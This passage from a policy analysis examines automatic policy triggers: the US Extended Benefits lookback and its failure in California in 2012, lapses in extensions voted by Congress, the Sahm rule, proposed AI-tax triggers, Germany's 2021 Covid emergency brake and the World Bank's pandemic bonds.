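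In the example above, adding a third year brings the old 4 percent back into the comparison, so the TUR test is met for another year before the same problem returns. Unemployment had surged by 2009, and EB began to switch off in most states in 2012. Brookings found that as EB switched off, the gap widened between the number of long-term unemployed people and the number receiving emergency or extended benefits.

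### California in May 2012

The TUR trigger started California's EB period in the spring of 2009, when the state's TUR was 9.7 percent, high enough for the 20-week tier. The period ended in May 2012, although the TUR was then higher, at 10.9 percent. Nearly 100,000 people stopped receiving EB.

Extended Benefits ended in the state because its total unemployment rate no longer passed the lookback test, even with the extra year that Congress had allowed. A rate of 10.9 percent fails only if the rate was above 9.9 percent in the same months of each of the three previous years, so three years of very high unemployment had disqualified the state.

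California also had the 6 percent IUR option, which has no lookback and should have protected the state from this problem. But the official IUR, which excludes people on extensions, was only 3.89 percent. When Bell and colleagues added those people, the rate was about 7.56 percent, and they estimate that it would have stayed above 6 percent until roughly September.

### The case for the lookback

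Supporters of a lookback want to distinguish a recession from a labor market that is always weak. The Senate Finance Committee (1979) reasoned that people need more time to find work when jobs are scarce. It objected that the national trigger then in force could add three months of benefits in a state where unemployment was neither particularly high nor growing. On this view, EB is for temporary slumps, and another 13 weeks of benefits will not solve the problem of a state where unemployment has been 7 percent for decades.

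The lookback also substitutes for seasonal adjustment. Bell and colleagues quote *Why triggers fail* (Wenger and Walters, 2006), which reported that the lookback arose mainly because seasonally adjusting every state's weekly claims was costly and difficult.

Seasonal swings justify a lookback only for the insured unemployment rate (IUR), because the Bureau of Labor Statistics already seasonally adjusts the total unemployment rate (TUR). Congress gave the TUR trigger a lookback anyway. Even for the IUR, comparing this January with last January isolates the seasonal effect only if last year was an ordinary year. In the second year of a slump, the comparison also removes part of the slump's effect on the rate.

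The other argument has a similar problem. After two years, a state where unemployment rose from 4 to 10 percent and stayed there has the same lookback ratio as a state that has been at 10 percent for decades. The test was supposed to exclude only the second state, but it excludes both. It works early in a recession, when the baseline years are normal, but stops working as the recession continues.

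Wenger and Walters concluded that the EB triggers fail as a way of extending benefits and that minor adjustments are unlikely to help. California's experience is consistent with their conclusion. Even with a longer lookback, the program switched off there while unemployment was above 10 percent.

The lookback would also have limited the remedy that Bell and colleagues proposed in 2021, which was for Congress to include extension claimants in the IUR. Until that spring, most states could pass the lookback easily because both comparison years predated the mass layoffs. By summer, one of those years would include the layoffs. A state with a broader rate of 2 percent in June 2019 and 14 percent in June 2020 would need 9.6 percent in June 2021, so a rate like Minnesota's 7.41 percent would not be enough.

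Brookings warned in August 2020 that EB could start to lapse by the spring of 2021, largely because of the lookback. By the end of March 2021, EB had already ended in 32 states and territories because of the narrow count of claimants.

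## Automatic extensions compared with extensions voted by Congress

Because Extended Benefits (EB) reach few people and can stop too soon, Congress has repeatedly voted for extra weeks of benefits. It has passed temporary expansions of unemployment insurance nine times, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a 2026 brief from the think tank Equitable Growth. Lawmakers can fit each extension to the recession, but extensions have expiry dates, and Congress does not always renew them in time.

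### How voted extensions have lapsed

The Great Recession began in December 2007, and Congress created an emergency benefits program the following summer. Lawmakers amended the original law 11 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC08)*. Over five and a half years, the program paid more than $260 billion to over 24 million people.

Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC) lapsed five times before it ended, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *EUC History Lesson* (2014). Four lapses came in 2010 and lasted 2, 11, 49 and 16 days. The fifth lasted 3 days around New Year 2013. Before the 49-day lapse, both houses had passed bills to renew the program, so states kept taking claims and checking eligibility but held payments until the president signed the renewal. Some people waited weeks for their money while unemployment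 was close to 10 percent.

When the program expired for good in December 2013, neither house had voted to renew it. States soon stopped checking eligibility, and by March 2014 some said they could not feasibly reopen it. Many states still had fairly high unemployment. If benefits had continued in each state until its unemployment rate fell to 6 percent, 27 states would have had longer benefits in 2014 and seven would still have had them in 2016, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid*. With a 5 percent threshold, the numbers would have been 37 and 21.

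The pandemic unemployment programs formally lapsed for only one day in December 2020. Congress passed a renewal on December 21, but President Trump did not sign it until December 27, the day after the programs expired. By then, states had told workers that their benefits were ending and had begun to move them off the programs, according to The Century Foundation's *Tardy Stimulus Action Causes Pandemic Unemployment Benefit Delays*. The think tank calculated that unemployed people received $17.6 billion less than they were due in the first four weeks of January, a shortfall of 38 percent. At the end of that month, it could not confirm that 13 states were paying the emergency benefits for the long-term unemployed.

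In California, people who still had weeks left on their claims at the deadline moved to the renewed benefits fairly smoothly. About 185,000 others had used up their benefits before December 26 and needed new claims, which the state's computers could not yet handle, according to state figures in the Paso Robles Daily News' *Pandemic-related unemployment claims continue to rise*. ABC10's *185,000 backlogged unemployment recipients can now certify with EDD* reported that these people had to wait until March 2021 to certify that they were still out of work and eligible for payment. They could then claim for the weeks they had missed, but the renewed benefits were due to begin expiring on March 14.

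The late signature explains only part of this delay. Minnesota was paying the renewed benefits by January 4, while states with older computer systems took weeks longer. The new law had also changed some eligibility rules. A permanent trigger would let states write and test their software before a crisis, though they would have to pay for that work in years when few people claim benefits.

### What economists and senators have proposed instead

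In May 2019, when unemployment was low, Brookings (2019) published *Recession Ready*, a book of proposals for policies that would start automatically in a downturn. Its chapter on unemployment insurance, Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese's *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* (2019), points out that programs voted by Congress have often started late as well as lapsed. The 1991 and 2002 programs began after the recessions they responded to had ended.

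The chapter's proposal would keep EB's trigger based on the total unemployment rate (TUR) but remove the lookback, which had ended benefits in long slumps. The federal government would pay the full cost, so states would no longer have a financial reason to refuse the trigger. Two further tiers would raise the maximum to 60 weeks of regular and extended benefits when a state's rate passes 9 percent, and to 73 weeks when it passes 10 percent. Everyone drawing unemployment benefits in a state where EB is on would get an extra $50 a week.

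Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese estimated the cost of each change by simulating four recessions. In one resembling the Great Recession, the existing program would cost $15.7 billion a year while unemployment was above 6.5 percent. Removing the lookback would add $7.7 billion a year, the new tiers $3.1 billion and the $50 increase $17.6 billion. In a mild recession, the first two changes would cost nothing, because the lookback would not end benefits early and unemployment would not reach 9 percent. The $50 increase would still cost $13.3 billion. In both cases, most of the added cost comes from paying people more rather than from changing the triggers. The estimates apply the national unemployment rate to every state and assume that everyone eligible claims, so they are probably too high.

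The two economists expected their plan to do little for the economy as a whole, because few people have used up their regular benefits early in a recession. A year into the simulated Great Recession, only 0.8 percent of the labor force had been out of work for 27 to 46 weeks and could have drawn extended benefits. The main argument for longer benefits is therefore that they protect the people who receive them.

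Several of these ideas reached Congress. In 2020, *Reforming Unemployment Insurance to Automatically Respond to Deteriorating Economic Conditions*, from Senator Bennet's office, proposed full federal funding, a series of tiers, no lookback and the same $50 increase. It went further on regular benefits, which would replace at least 75 percent of wages, up to a ceiling, and 100 percent during a national public health emergency. Bennet later joined Senator Ron Wyden in proposing to make pandemic-style benefit expansions permanent, with state and national unemployment rates as triggers.

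### The Sahm rule and its signal in 2024

A threshold of 6.5 percent can be slow to respond when a recession starts from low unemployment. In her chapter of *Recession Ready*, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households automatically, using a trigger that watches how fast unemployment is rising:

Sahm reading = current three-month average of the national unemployment rate − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

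The trigger activates when the reading reaches 0.5 percentage points. For example, if the lowest average in the past year was 4.0 percent, it activates when the average reaches 4.5 percent.

The Sahm rule identifies recessions that have just begun, which the official arbiters may take a year to declare. It signaled all nine recessions since 1960 by their fourth month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). In 1959 and 1969 it also gave a signal before the recession started, and in 1976 it gave one when no recession followed. Sahm chose the rule to fit this history, so its success in past recessions is weaker evidence than success in new ones would be.

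In July 2024 the Sahm rule reading reached 0.53, with unemployment at 4.3 percent. Sahm had already warned that the rule was probably exaggerating the weakness, because immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic had changed the number of people looking for work (Fortune, 2024). When more people start looking, the unemployment rate can rise even if nobody loses a job. But the Congressional Research Service attributed almost two-thirds of the increase in unemployment over the preceding year to people who had lost jobs or whose temporary jobs had ended.

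No recession followed, but hiring was poor. Sahm wrote in *A Year With No Jobs*, published in her newsletter Stay-At-Home Macro, that the weakness had begun in the summer of 2024 and that net job growth in 2025 may have been close to zero. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* had fallen to 0.07 by June 2026 and was still below the threshold in mid-November.

Whether the 2024 signal was a false alarm depends on which policy it would have triggered. Payments to every household would have been hard to justify while the economy was still growing. Extra weeks of unemployment benefits would have cost far less and gone to people looking for work when few employers were hiring.

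Governments also cannot use the rule to decide when to stop benefits. If unemployment jumps from 4 to 10 percent and stays there, the reading rises to 6 percentage points and then returns to zero within about 15 months, once every average in the comparison is 10 percent. A program that uses the Sahm rule to start benefits therefore needs another condition, such as the level of unemployment, to continue them.

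Employ America's *Even If Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* objects to treating a Sahm rule reading just under 0.5 as safe and one just over it as a recession. It cites the economists Michaillat and Saez, who use a similar indicator to calculate the probability of a recession. That probability grows as their indicator rises from 0.3 to 0.8. A government could in principle increase aid along with the probability, though people would find it harder to predict what they would receive.

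### Replaying two recessions

In *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, the economists Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) tested whether automatic triggers would have done better than Congress. They circulated the study as a working paper of the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute and published it in May 2022.

The researchers simulated a population and followed each person week by week from 1996 to 2019. In any week a person could be employed, on temporary layoff, unemployed for another reason and eligible for benefits, unemployed but ineligible, or out of the labor force. The chance of moving between these groups depended on the state of the economy and the person's history, and the totals had to match official figures on how many people moved into and out of work. The simulation produced a complete record of how long each person in each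 state had been unemployed, which official statistics lack. The researchers could then apply any benefit formula to the years from 2001 to 2015 and count the weeks of benefits it would have paid.

They tested 18 formulas. Each used one of three sets of tiers based on a state's unemployment rate, and some added a Sahm trigger that lengthened benefits for six months. When the trigger switched off, people already drawing extended benefits lost their remaining weeks under some formulas, as they do under EB, and kept some or all of them under others.

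| Design | Indicator | Thresholds | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current EB, TUR option | State rate, with lookback | 6.5%; 8% | 13; 20 |
| *Recession Ready* | State rate | 6.5%; 8%; 9%; 10% | 13; 20; 34; 47 |
| Simulated, one tier | State rate | 6.5% | 26 |
| Simulated, three tiers | State rate | 6.5%; 7.5%; 8.5% | 26; 39; 52 |
| Simulated, four tiers | State rate | 5.5%; 6.5%; 7.5%; 8.5% | 13; 26; 39; 52 |
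| Simulated Sahm trigger | National rate | Rise of 0.5 points | 26 or 52 |

The researchers used the national rate for the Sahm trigger because state figures proved too unreliable. After the national trigger activated, a state's unemployment rate rose by at least another percentage point within six months in about half of cases, and fell in none. When they applied the rule to each state's own rate, unemployment often stayed level or fell after the signal, even with a threshold of a full percentage point. Part of the problem was that a real trigger would have to use the first estimates of state unemployment, which differed from later revisions.

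Chodorow-Reich and colleagues then compared the formulas with what Congress had done, using two measures, coverage and targeting. Coverage was the share of people running out of regular benefits who could draw more. Targeting was the average condition of the labor market in the weeks when people drew the extra benefits, measured by the unemployment rate and the number of job vacancies per unemployed person. A policy scored well on targeting if most of its payments went out when jobs were hardest to find.

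Adding a Sahm trigger did not improve targeting in any version. The trigger can act when unemployment is low and has only started to rise, so it sends some benefits to places where jobs are still fairly easy to find. The 2024 signal would have added at least 26 weeks of benefits nationwide when unemployment was 4.3 percent. An early trigger is meant instead to help people who have already been out of work for months when a recession begins, and who would otherwise get nothing until unemployment reached a high level. In the Great Recession, the national rate did not pass 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months after the recession began. Emergency benefits from Congress began sooner, in July.

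Over the whole period, the extensions voted by Congress covered about as many people as the four-tier formula, or as the three-tier formula with a 26-week Sahm trigger, but concentrated the benefits in weaker labor markets. This goes against a common view among economists that measures passed by vote come too late.

The result probably depends partly on the formulas tested. None of the sets of tiers offers more than 52 extra weeks, while Congress and EB together offered up to 73 in some states during the Great Recession. A formula with higher tiers could also spend more when jobs are scarcest. The laws Congress passed also contained triggers. From November 2008, the emergency program paid up to 20 extra weeks in every state and another 13 where unemployment was above 6 percent. The study therefore compares formulas that Congress wrote and revised during particular recessions with formulas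 meant for every recession, and it is not surprising that the revised ones fitted better.

Neither measure gives much weight to interruptions. A seven-week lapse barely changes a 15-year average, although it may leave people unable to pay their rent. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues acknowledge this problem, counting seven lapses between 2002 and 2012 and another at the start of 2021. They also note that the maximum number of extra weeks dropped from 67 to zero in January 2014, and that people can plan their spending and job search better under a known rule. They warn that Congress may not act as generously in the next recession as it did in the last two. The simulation ends before the pandemic, when Congress acted within weeks in March 2020 and then let benefits lapse in December.

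### Whether triggers would cost more

The third finding is that automatic extensions would have cost almost no more than Congress spent anyway. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, has to compare a proposed trigger with current law. Current law includes no future emergency programs, so the trigger looks like new spending. Gruber told MIT News, in *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*, that this scoring method is in some sense why automatic triggers never pass.

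The simulation ignores any effect of longer benefits on job searches. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese report that most studies find a 13-week extension lengthens the average spell of unemployment by about one week, which would raise the cost somewhat. Extensions voted by Congress would have the same effect, so the omission matters less for comparing the two kinds of extension than for estimating the total cost.

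*Automatic Stimulus* (2022), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, applied the Wyden-Bennet proposal to the past two recessions and reached a very different conclusion on cost. It found that after the Great Recession every state would have paid the emergency benefits for nearly two more years, however low its own unemployment. A few would still have been paying them just before the pandemic, when national unemployment was at its lowest since the 1960s. During the pandemic, most of the additional money would have gone to Democratic states, which had higher unemployment. Nearly all Republican states also chose to end the federal payments in mid-2021, and the analysis includes that choice in its comparison.

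Both findings on cost can be right. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues changed only the number of weeks and studied formulas about as generous as Congress had been, while the Wyden-Bennet plan also raised weekly payments and used more lenient switch-off rules. The institute also treats what Congress voted as the appropriate amount, so it counts any formula that pays for longer as excessive. By the Economic Policy Institute's figures, however, Congress ended the extensions too early in 2013. The disagreement is largely about how much help unemployed people should get, and a trigger can be set to provide more or less.

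The evidence therefore supports triggers mainly as a safeguard against deadlock in Congress. Triggers could provide about as many weeks of benefits as lawmakers have approved in the past, at a similar cost, and benefits would continue if a deadline passed without a vote. The evidence does not suggest that a fixed formula would time extensions better than lawmakers did. Congress could also combine the two, using a permanent formula to set a minimum and voting to add weeks. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese expect that lawmakers might still want emergency benefits in an unusually long or severe recession.

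### Triggers for job losses caused by AI

In August 2026, three Democratic members of the House, Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee, introduced a bill that would tax major AI companies and raise the tax automatically if unemployment climbs. As Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, a company would pay tax on either its revenue from AI services or the value of the tokens (small units of text or other data) its models process, whichever tax is higher. The rates would be 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would rise with unemployment above that level. The money would create jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care.

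The bill's base tax rates apply even when unemployment is low, and only the increases depend on the trigger. The trigger uses the overall unemployment rate, which does not distinguish job losses caused by AI from others. If a banking crisis pushed unemployment to 8 percent, AI companies would pay the higher rates although they had not caused the losses. If workers replaced by AI gave up looking for jobs, they would not count as unemployed and the tax would not rise. The design makes more sense as a way to raise money for public jobs when people need them than as a way to charge companies for the harm they do.

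The bill is one of several recent proposals to prepare for job losses from AI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has proposed an "AI dividend." Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, which does not depend on a rise in unemployment, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a stake in the companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that the government could take 3 percent of the revenue from the use of AI models and redistribute it.

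A trigger aimed at AI alone would need a count of the jobs that AI has eliminated. Two bills described by Osmonbekov could help produce one. A bill that Jacobs co-sponsored would make large employers and federal agencies report layoffs related to AI, and the bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor. But employers' accounts of their own layoffs are weak evidence. Equitable Growth observes that employers already blame AI for layoffs whether or not the evidence supports the claim. AI companies would have a reason to dispute the count if a tax depended on it, and workers would have a reason to push for their layoffs to be classified as AI-related if that brought them more help.

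The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, by an economist, avoids this problem by recommending repairs to ordinary unemployment insurance, which covers eligible workers whether they lose their jobs to software, a financial crisis or a pandemic. It recalls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. If Congress had created subsidies for displaced radiologists, it would have spent money on a profession that went on to thrive. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* also favors repairing the existing system, and supports legislation by Wyden, Bennet and Representative Don Beyer to make the repairs before large job losses occur.

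A scholar at the American Enterprise Institute objects to part of that agenda in the New York Post op-ed *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* (2026), which attacks Wyden's proposal to revive the pandemic program for the self-employed and others outside regular unemployment insurance. According to the op-ed, 36 percent of that program's payments were improper, and the temporary federal programs together lost more than $200 billion to fraud and error. The scholar also argues that nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. The scholar would instead merge 70 existing programs, which receive over $115 billion a year, into grants that states could use for retraining or relocation.

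Fraud is a serious objection to reviving the program in its old form, but it has more to do with who qualifies and how states check claims than with what triggers the benefits. NELP blames much of the fraud on haste, since underfunded agencies had to build new programs with outdated technology while claims were pouring in. A permanent program would give them time to set up better checks. A weakness of the capped grants is that the amount would not rise automatically when more people lost their jobs.

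Equitable Growth supports repairing unemployment insurance but doubts that it would be enough if AI eliminated many jobs for good. Recent graduates who have never held a job usually cannot claim benefits, and neither can most freelancers. In 2022, almost three-quarters of the unemployed people who might have been eligible did not apply. In 2026, claims have not risen in line with unemployment, so EB's mandatory trigger, which is based on claims, could miss some job losses.

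Slow job losses would also fail to set off other triggers. Suppose AI raises unemployment by a quarter of a percentage point each year, from 4.5 percent to 6.5 percent over eight years. The Sahm reading would never exceed 0.25. EB's optional TUR trigger would stay off even at 6.5 percent, because the lookback requires the rate to be at least 10 percent higher than it was two years earlier, when it would have been 6.0 percent. The *Recession Ready* version, which has no lookback, would switch on and give people another 13 weeks to search for work. Someone whose occupation was disappearing might need longer than that to learn a new one.

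## Fixed-number triggers in epidemics: Germany's emergency brake and the World Bank's pandemic insurance

Unemployment usually builds over months, so a trigger that acts a few weeks late can still be mostly effective, but infections can double in a week or two. Two triggers used during the Covid-19 pandemic relied on fixed epidemic numbers, one in a German statute and the other in contracts between the World Bank and investors. Both included conditions to keep a brief rise in the figures from setting them off. These conditions took a few days to meet in Germany and more than three months under the World Bank's contracts.

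### How the emergency brake worked

In March 2021, Germany's state governments agreed to tighten restrictions wherever infections passed a set level, but they applied the agreement unevenly. Parliament responded with the "federal emergency brake", section 28b of the Infection Protection Act, which was in force from April 22 to June 30, 2021. Its indicator was the seven-day incidence, the number of new infections reported per 100,000 residents over a week, as published by the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. Counting over a week evens out the weekend dip in reporting by laboratories and health offices. A district of 200,000 people passed the threshold of 100 when it had more than 200 new infections in seven days.

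Once a district's incidence had exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, the restrictions applied from "the day after next", according to the statutory text quoted in a paper of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. A district above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday therefore came under the rules on Friday. A household could meet only one outsider at a time. People had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. unless they had a recognized reason to go out, though they could exercise alone until midnight. The law also restricted shops and leisure facilities.

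Above a threshold of 150, shops could no longer admit customers by appointment, under the version sent to the Bundesrat, which represents the states. Schools had to teach in alternating groups above 100 and stop classroom lessons above 165, although states could exempt final-year classes and special schools.

The basic restrictions ended after incidence had stayed below 100 for five consecutive working days, again with a two-day delay, according to the research service of the Bundestag. If a district was below 100 from Monday to Friday, its restrictions ended on Sunday. One day above the threshold restarted the count. Like the 13-week minimum in Extended Benefits, the longer count kept districts near the threshold from opening and closing every few days.

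According to a paper from the Berlin House of Representatives, the restrictions took effect directly by law, without a further decision by any authority. Local officials could not keep schools open, even if they thought that an outbreak in one factory did not justify closing every school in the district. States could still go further, because the draft bill from the German Federal Ministry of Health left stricter state rules in force.

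In its draft, the ministry justified the threshold of 100 on the grounds that earlier measures, which began at an incidence of 50, had not been effective enough to stop incidence from doubling. This supports stronger measures, but does not explain why they should wait until incidence had doubled.

### The brake's effect and the court's ruling

Germany's incidence peaked in the last week of April, only days after the law took effect. New restrictions usually take a week or more to show up in the figures, because infected people need time to develop symptoms, get tested and be counted. Other factors, such as existing state rules, vaccination or people's own caution, had therefore probably begun to slow the epidemic. The brake may still have sped up the decline.

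It is hard to measure the brake's effect by comparing districts above and below the threshold. Districts came under the brake when their figures were unusually high, and such figures often fall again without any new measure. People in a district at 95 may also have become more careful in order to avoid the restrictions. In that case the trigger would have reduced infections even where the brake never applied, and a simple comparison would understate its effect.

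Opponents challenged the law at once. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group that brought one of the cases, reports that the Federal Constitutional Court refused on May 5 to suspend the curfews while it considered the challenges. The court rejected the complaints in November, announcing the decision in *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021). The headnotes to its order, *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), require curfews to meet the ordinary constitutional tests "in every respect", even in an emergency. But the court gave lawmakers wide latitude in judging the danger and choosing a response, which a law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *Situation of extreme danger*, describes as broad discretion without "carte blanche".

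In *School closures were permissible on the basis of the information available in April 2021*, the Federal Constitutional Court recognized for the first time that children have a right to school education that they can assert against the state. It nevertheless upheld the closures on the basis of what lawmakers could know when they acted. This reasoning protects a threshold that later turns out to have been badly chosen, but less so if the legislature keeps or revives it after better evidence has appeared.

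The court published its rulings on November 30, 2021, during a fourth wave. The brake had been out of force for five months, so no federal trigger imposed closures even where infections had reached ten times the old threshold. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Final Decisions on the Federal Emergency Brake* reports that some regions had more than 1,000 infections per 100,000 residents in a week, while politicians still shied away from another national lockdown.

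### When infections no longer predicted hospital admissions

Lawmakers wanted the brake to keep hospitals able to treat everyone who needed care. Incidence was an early indicator of pressure on hospitals because people usually test positive before they become ill enough to need a bed. But it works only while the share of infections that lead to hospital admission stays fairly stable.

Vaccination changed that ratio. Suppose that 4 percent of infected people need hospital care, so an incidence of 100 leads to four admissions per 100,000 residents. If vaccination cuts the share to 1 percent, the same incidence leads to one admission, and incidence has to reach 400 to produce four. Parliament could have raised the threshold, but no single number would have suited every district, because vaccination rates differed and the most vulnerable people had been vaccinated first. Incidence also depended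 on how many people got tested. A district could lower its figure by testing less, just as a state can lower its insured unemployment rate by restricting regular benefits.

In September 2021, parliament made hospital admissions the main basis for stricter measures, counted as Covid-19 patients admitted per 100,000 residents over seven days. States could set their own thresholds until November, when federal and state leaders agreed on common ones of 3, 6 and 9.

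Admissions are closer to what the law was meant to control, but the figures were incomplete when officials needed them. Hospitals and health offices took time to report each case. The Robert Koch Institute also assigned each admission to the date a health office registered the infection, not the date the patient entered hospital. If an office registered an infection on November 1 and the patient was admitted on November 10, the admission was missing from the figure published for the first week of November. The institute added it to that week later, when officials were using a newer, equally incomplete figure.

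A state with a true rate of 8 could therefore publish a rate of 4 and stay below the threshold of 6. The shortfall grew when infections were rising quickly, because more of the week's patients had tested positive in the last few days and were not yet seriously ill. Statisticians can estimate the missing admissions, but then the trigger depends on a model as well as a count. Lawmakers can instead lower the threshold to allow for the delay, which works if the delay is stable.

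### What the World Bank insured

The World Bank designed its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after money came too slowly during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*.

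The insurance began in July 2017. The bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, contracts that work much like insurance policies. Bondholders would get their money back with interest after three years unless an outbreak met the payout conditions, in which case some or all of the money would go to the world's poorest countries. Donor governments paid the premiums. The riskier bonds paid investors 11.1 percentage points above a standard interbank rate, according to the World Bank (2017). Donors also funded a separate "cash window", which could pay for outbreaks that did not qualify for the insurance.

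The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. An outbreak had to meet all of them at once.

| Condition | Requirement | What it screens out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least 250 cases on a rolling count, and 250 deaths in countries that can borrow from the World Bank | Small outbreaks |
| Waiting period | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began | Short outbreaks and unreliable early data |
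| Confirmation | More than 20% of cases confirmed | Suspected cases that prove to be something else |
| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries | Outbreaks within one country |
| Growth | Exponential growth of cases in countries that can borrow from the World Bank | Outbreaks that are already fading |

AIR Worldwide, a risk-modeling company in Boston, checked the conditions against published WHO figures. The full terms filled a 386-page prospectus, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020).

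### Why the insurance did not pay for Ebola

The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed almost 2,300 people there, more than any other Ebola epidemic except the West African one. The insurance terms for Ebola set payouts of $45 million at 250 deaths, another $45 million at 750 and a final $60 million at 2,500, Strohecker reported for Reuters in 2019. Deaths had passed 250 by December 2018, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a directory of such bonds.

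The spread condition, which required 20 deaths in a second country, prevented any payout. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) reports only four deaths outside Congo, all in Uganda. Based on total deaths alone, the insurance would have paid $90 million. The condition also made the payout depend on how well Congo's neighbors contained the virus, since more deaths in Uganda would have brought Congo closer to receiving money.

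The World Bank replied that the insurance had done what it was designed to do. Michael Bennett, who headed the team responsible for the bonds, told Reuters that they covered cross-border events. He also warned that a structure rebuilt to fit the current outbreak might miss the next one. Madhav and colleagues largely accept this defense. They think critics should have focused less on the details of the trigger and more on the choice to insure only outbreaks that spread to several countries.

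But the bank had encouraged broader expectations. Its president, Jim Yong Kim, said in 2017 that cash would go out with the first case of Ebola. Only the cash window could have come close to that promise. It could pay after as few as 30 Ebola deaths in one country, according to Financial Advisor's *Investors Cash In on Ebola Bonds That Haven’t Paid Out*. A committee controlled the window and used its discretion to send $50 million to the Congo epidemic in 2019, but the automatic part of the facility paid nothing for that epidemic.

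### The payout for Covid-19

China had recorded 20 Covid-19 deaths by January 23, 2020, and Iran became the second country to reach that number on February 27, according to Freethink's *Why aren't the World Bank's pandemic bonds helping fight COVID-19?*. After the 12-week wait ended on March 23 (Associated Press in Insurance Journal, 2020), only the growth condition remained to be met.

AIR needed two weeks of data to calculate growth and a few more days to report the result. It first calculated that the condition had not been met, which investors learned on April 9. It then calculated that cases had been growing fast enough since March 31. AIR's report was dated April 16, more than 15 weeks after China had told the WHO about the outbreak and 11 weeks after the WHO had declared an international emergency.

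The first calculation may have failed because the growth test covered every country that can borrow from the World Bank, including China, although only the poorest countries could receive the money. Artemis suggests that the sharp fall in China's cases may have pulled the result down. If so, that fall delayed help for countries where the virus was just beginning to spread.

The insurance then paid $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus. This was all $150 million of the riskier cover, which included Ebola, and a sixth of the $275 million that mainly covered influenza. The bank divided the money among 64 countries on April 27, in grants of $1 million to $15 million. The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reported that the swaps paid in April and the bonds were due to follow in mid-May. The last of the money did not reach recipients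 until September.

The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world's total, when the conditions were met. By that measure, the insurance acted early for the people it was meant to help. But the count was low partly because many of these countries could do little testing. The cases also came from 59 countries, according to Meenan in *The future of pandemic financing*, so the disease was already too widespread to contain. By April 24, three days before the bank allocated the money, the count had risen to 35,195, Artemis reported.

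### Whether investors needed such strict conditions

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued that the triggers "had to be late" and complex to make a payout less likely. The London School of Economics' *World Bank pandemic financing scheme serves private sector interests over global health* (2019) reports that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions for a payout, Rift Valley fever in 2006 and the West African Ebola epidemic. It is reasonable for insurance against rare disasters to pay out rarely, but this fits poorly with a promise to stop outbreaks early.

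The researchers also reported that investors had received $114.5 million by mid-2019, which is hard to reconcile with the World Bank's figure of $107.2 million in premiums for the whole three years. On the bank's figures, the insurance paid out far more than it cost, but that was because a pandemic happened to strike in its last months. It does not show that the cover was worth buying in 2017. The Center for Global Development argues that it was not, because the World Bank could easily have carried the risk itself. In eight of the previous nine years, the bank's yearly payments to poor countries had changed by more than the whole insured sum. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, compared the arrangement to insuring his toaster.

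The main defense of the conditions is that investors would not have put up the money without terms they could verify. Meenan, a specialist in disaster finance, writes that investors require a "watertight, objective, and legally binding" account of when they will lose their money. Neither a committee's judgment nor a government's own estimate of its needs would meet that standard, so the World Bank tied the payout to public WHO figures and hired an outside company to check them.

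This explains why the contracts used fixed numbers, but not why they used these ones. Investors can verify 20 deaths in one country as easily as 20 deaths in each of two. The growth condition was the hardest to verify because, as Madhav and colleagues note, outsiders could not readily repeat the calculation. Meenan doubts that investors asked for this condition and thinks cost was probably a factor, because each extra condition makes a payout less likely and so lowers the premium. Madhav and colleagues suspect that the designers also wanted to reassure investors who were wary of a new product. Either way, the extra conditions made the insurance easier to sell or cheaper to buy, but slower to pay out.

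Other disaster insurance has been both verifiable and fast. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours that it would pay, because its trigger depended mainly on the earthquake's magnitude. Epidemics can't be measured that quickly, because early counts are incomplete and the countries that most need money may lack the laboratories to confirm their cases. In a more recent policy for Senegal, the insurer African Risk Capacity accepts some of that uncertainty so that it can pay in the earliest stages of an Ebola outbreak.

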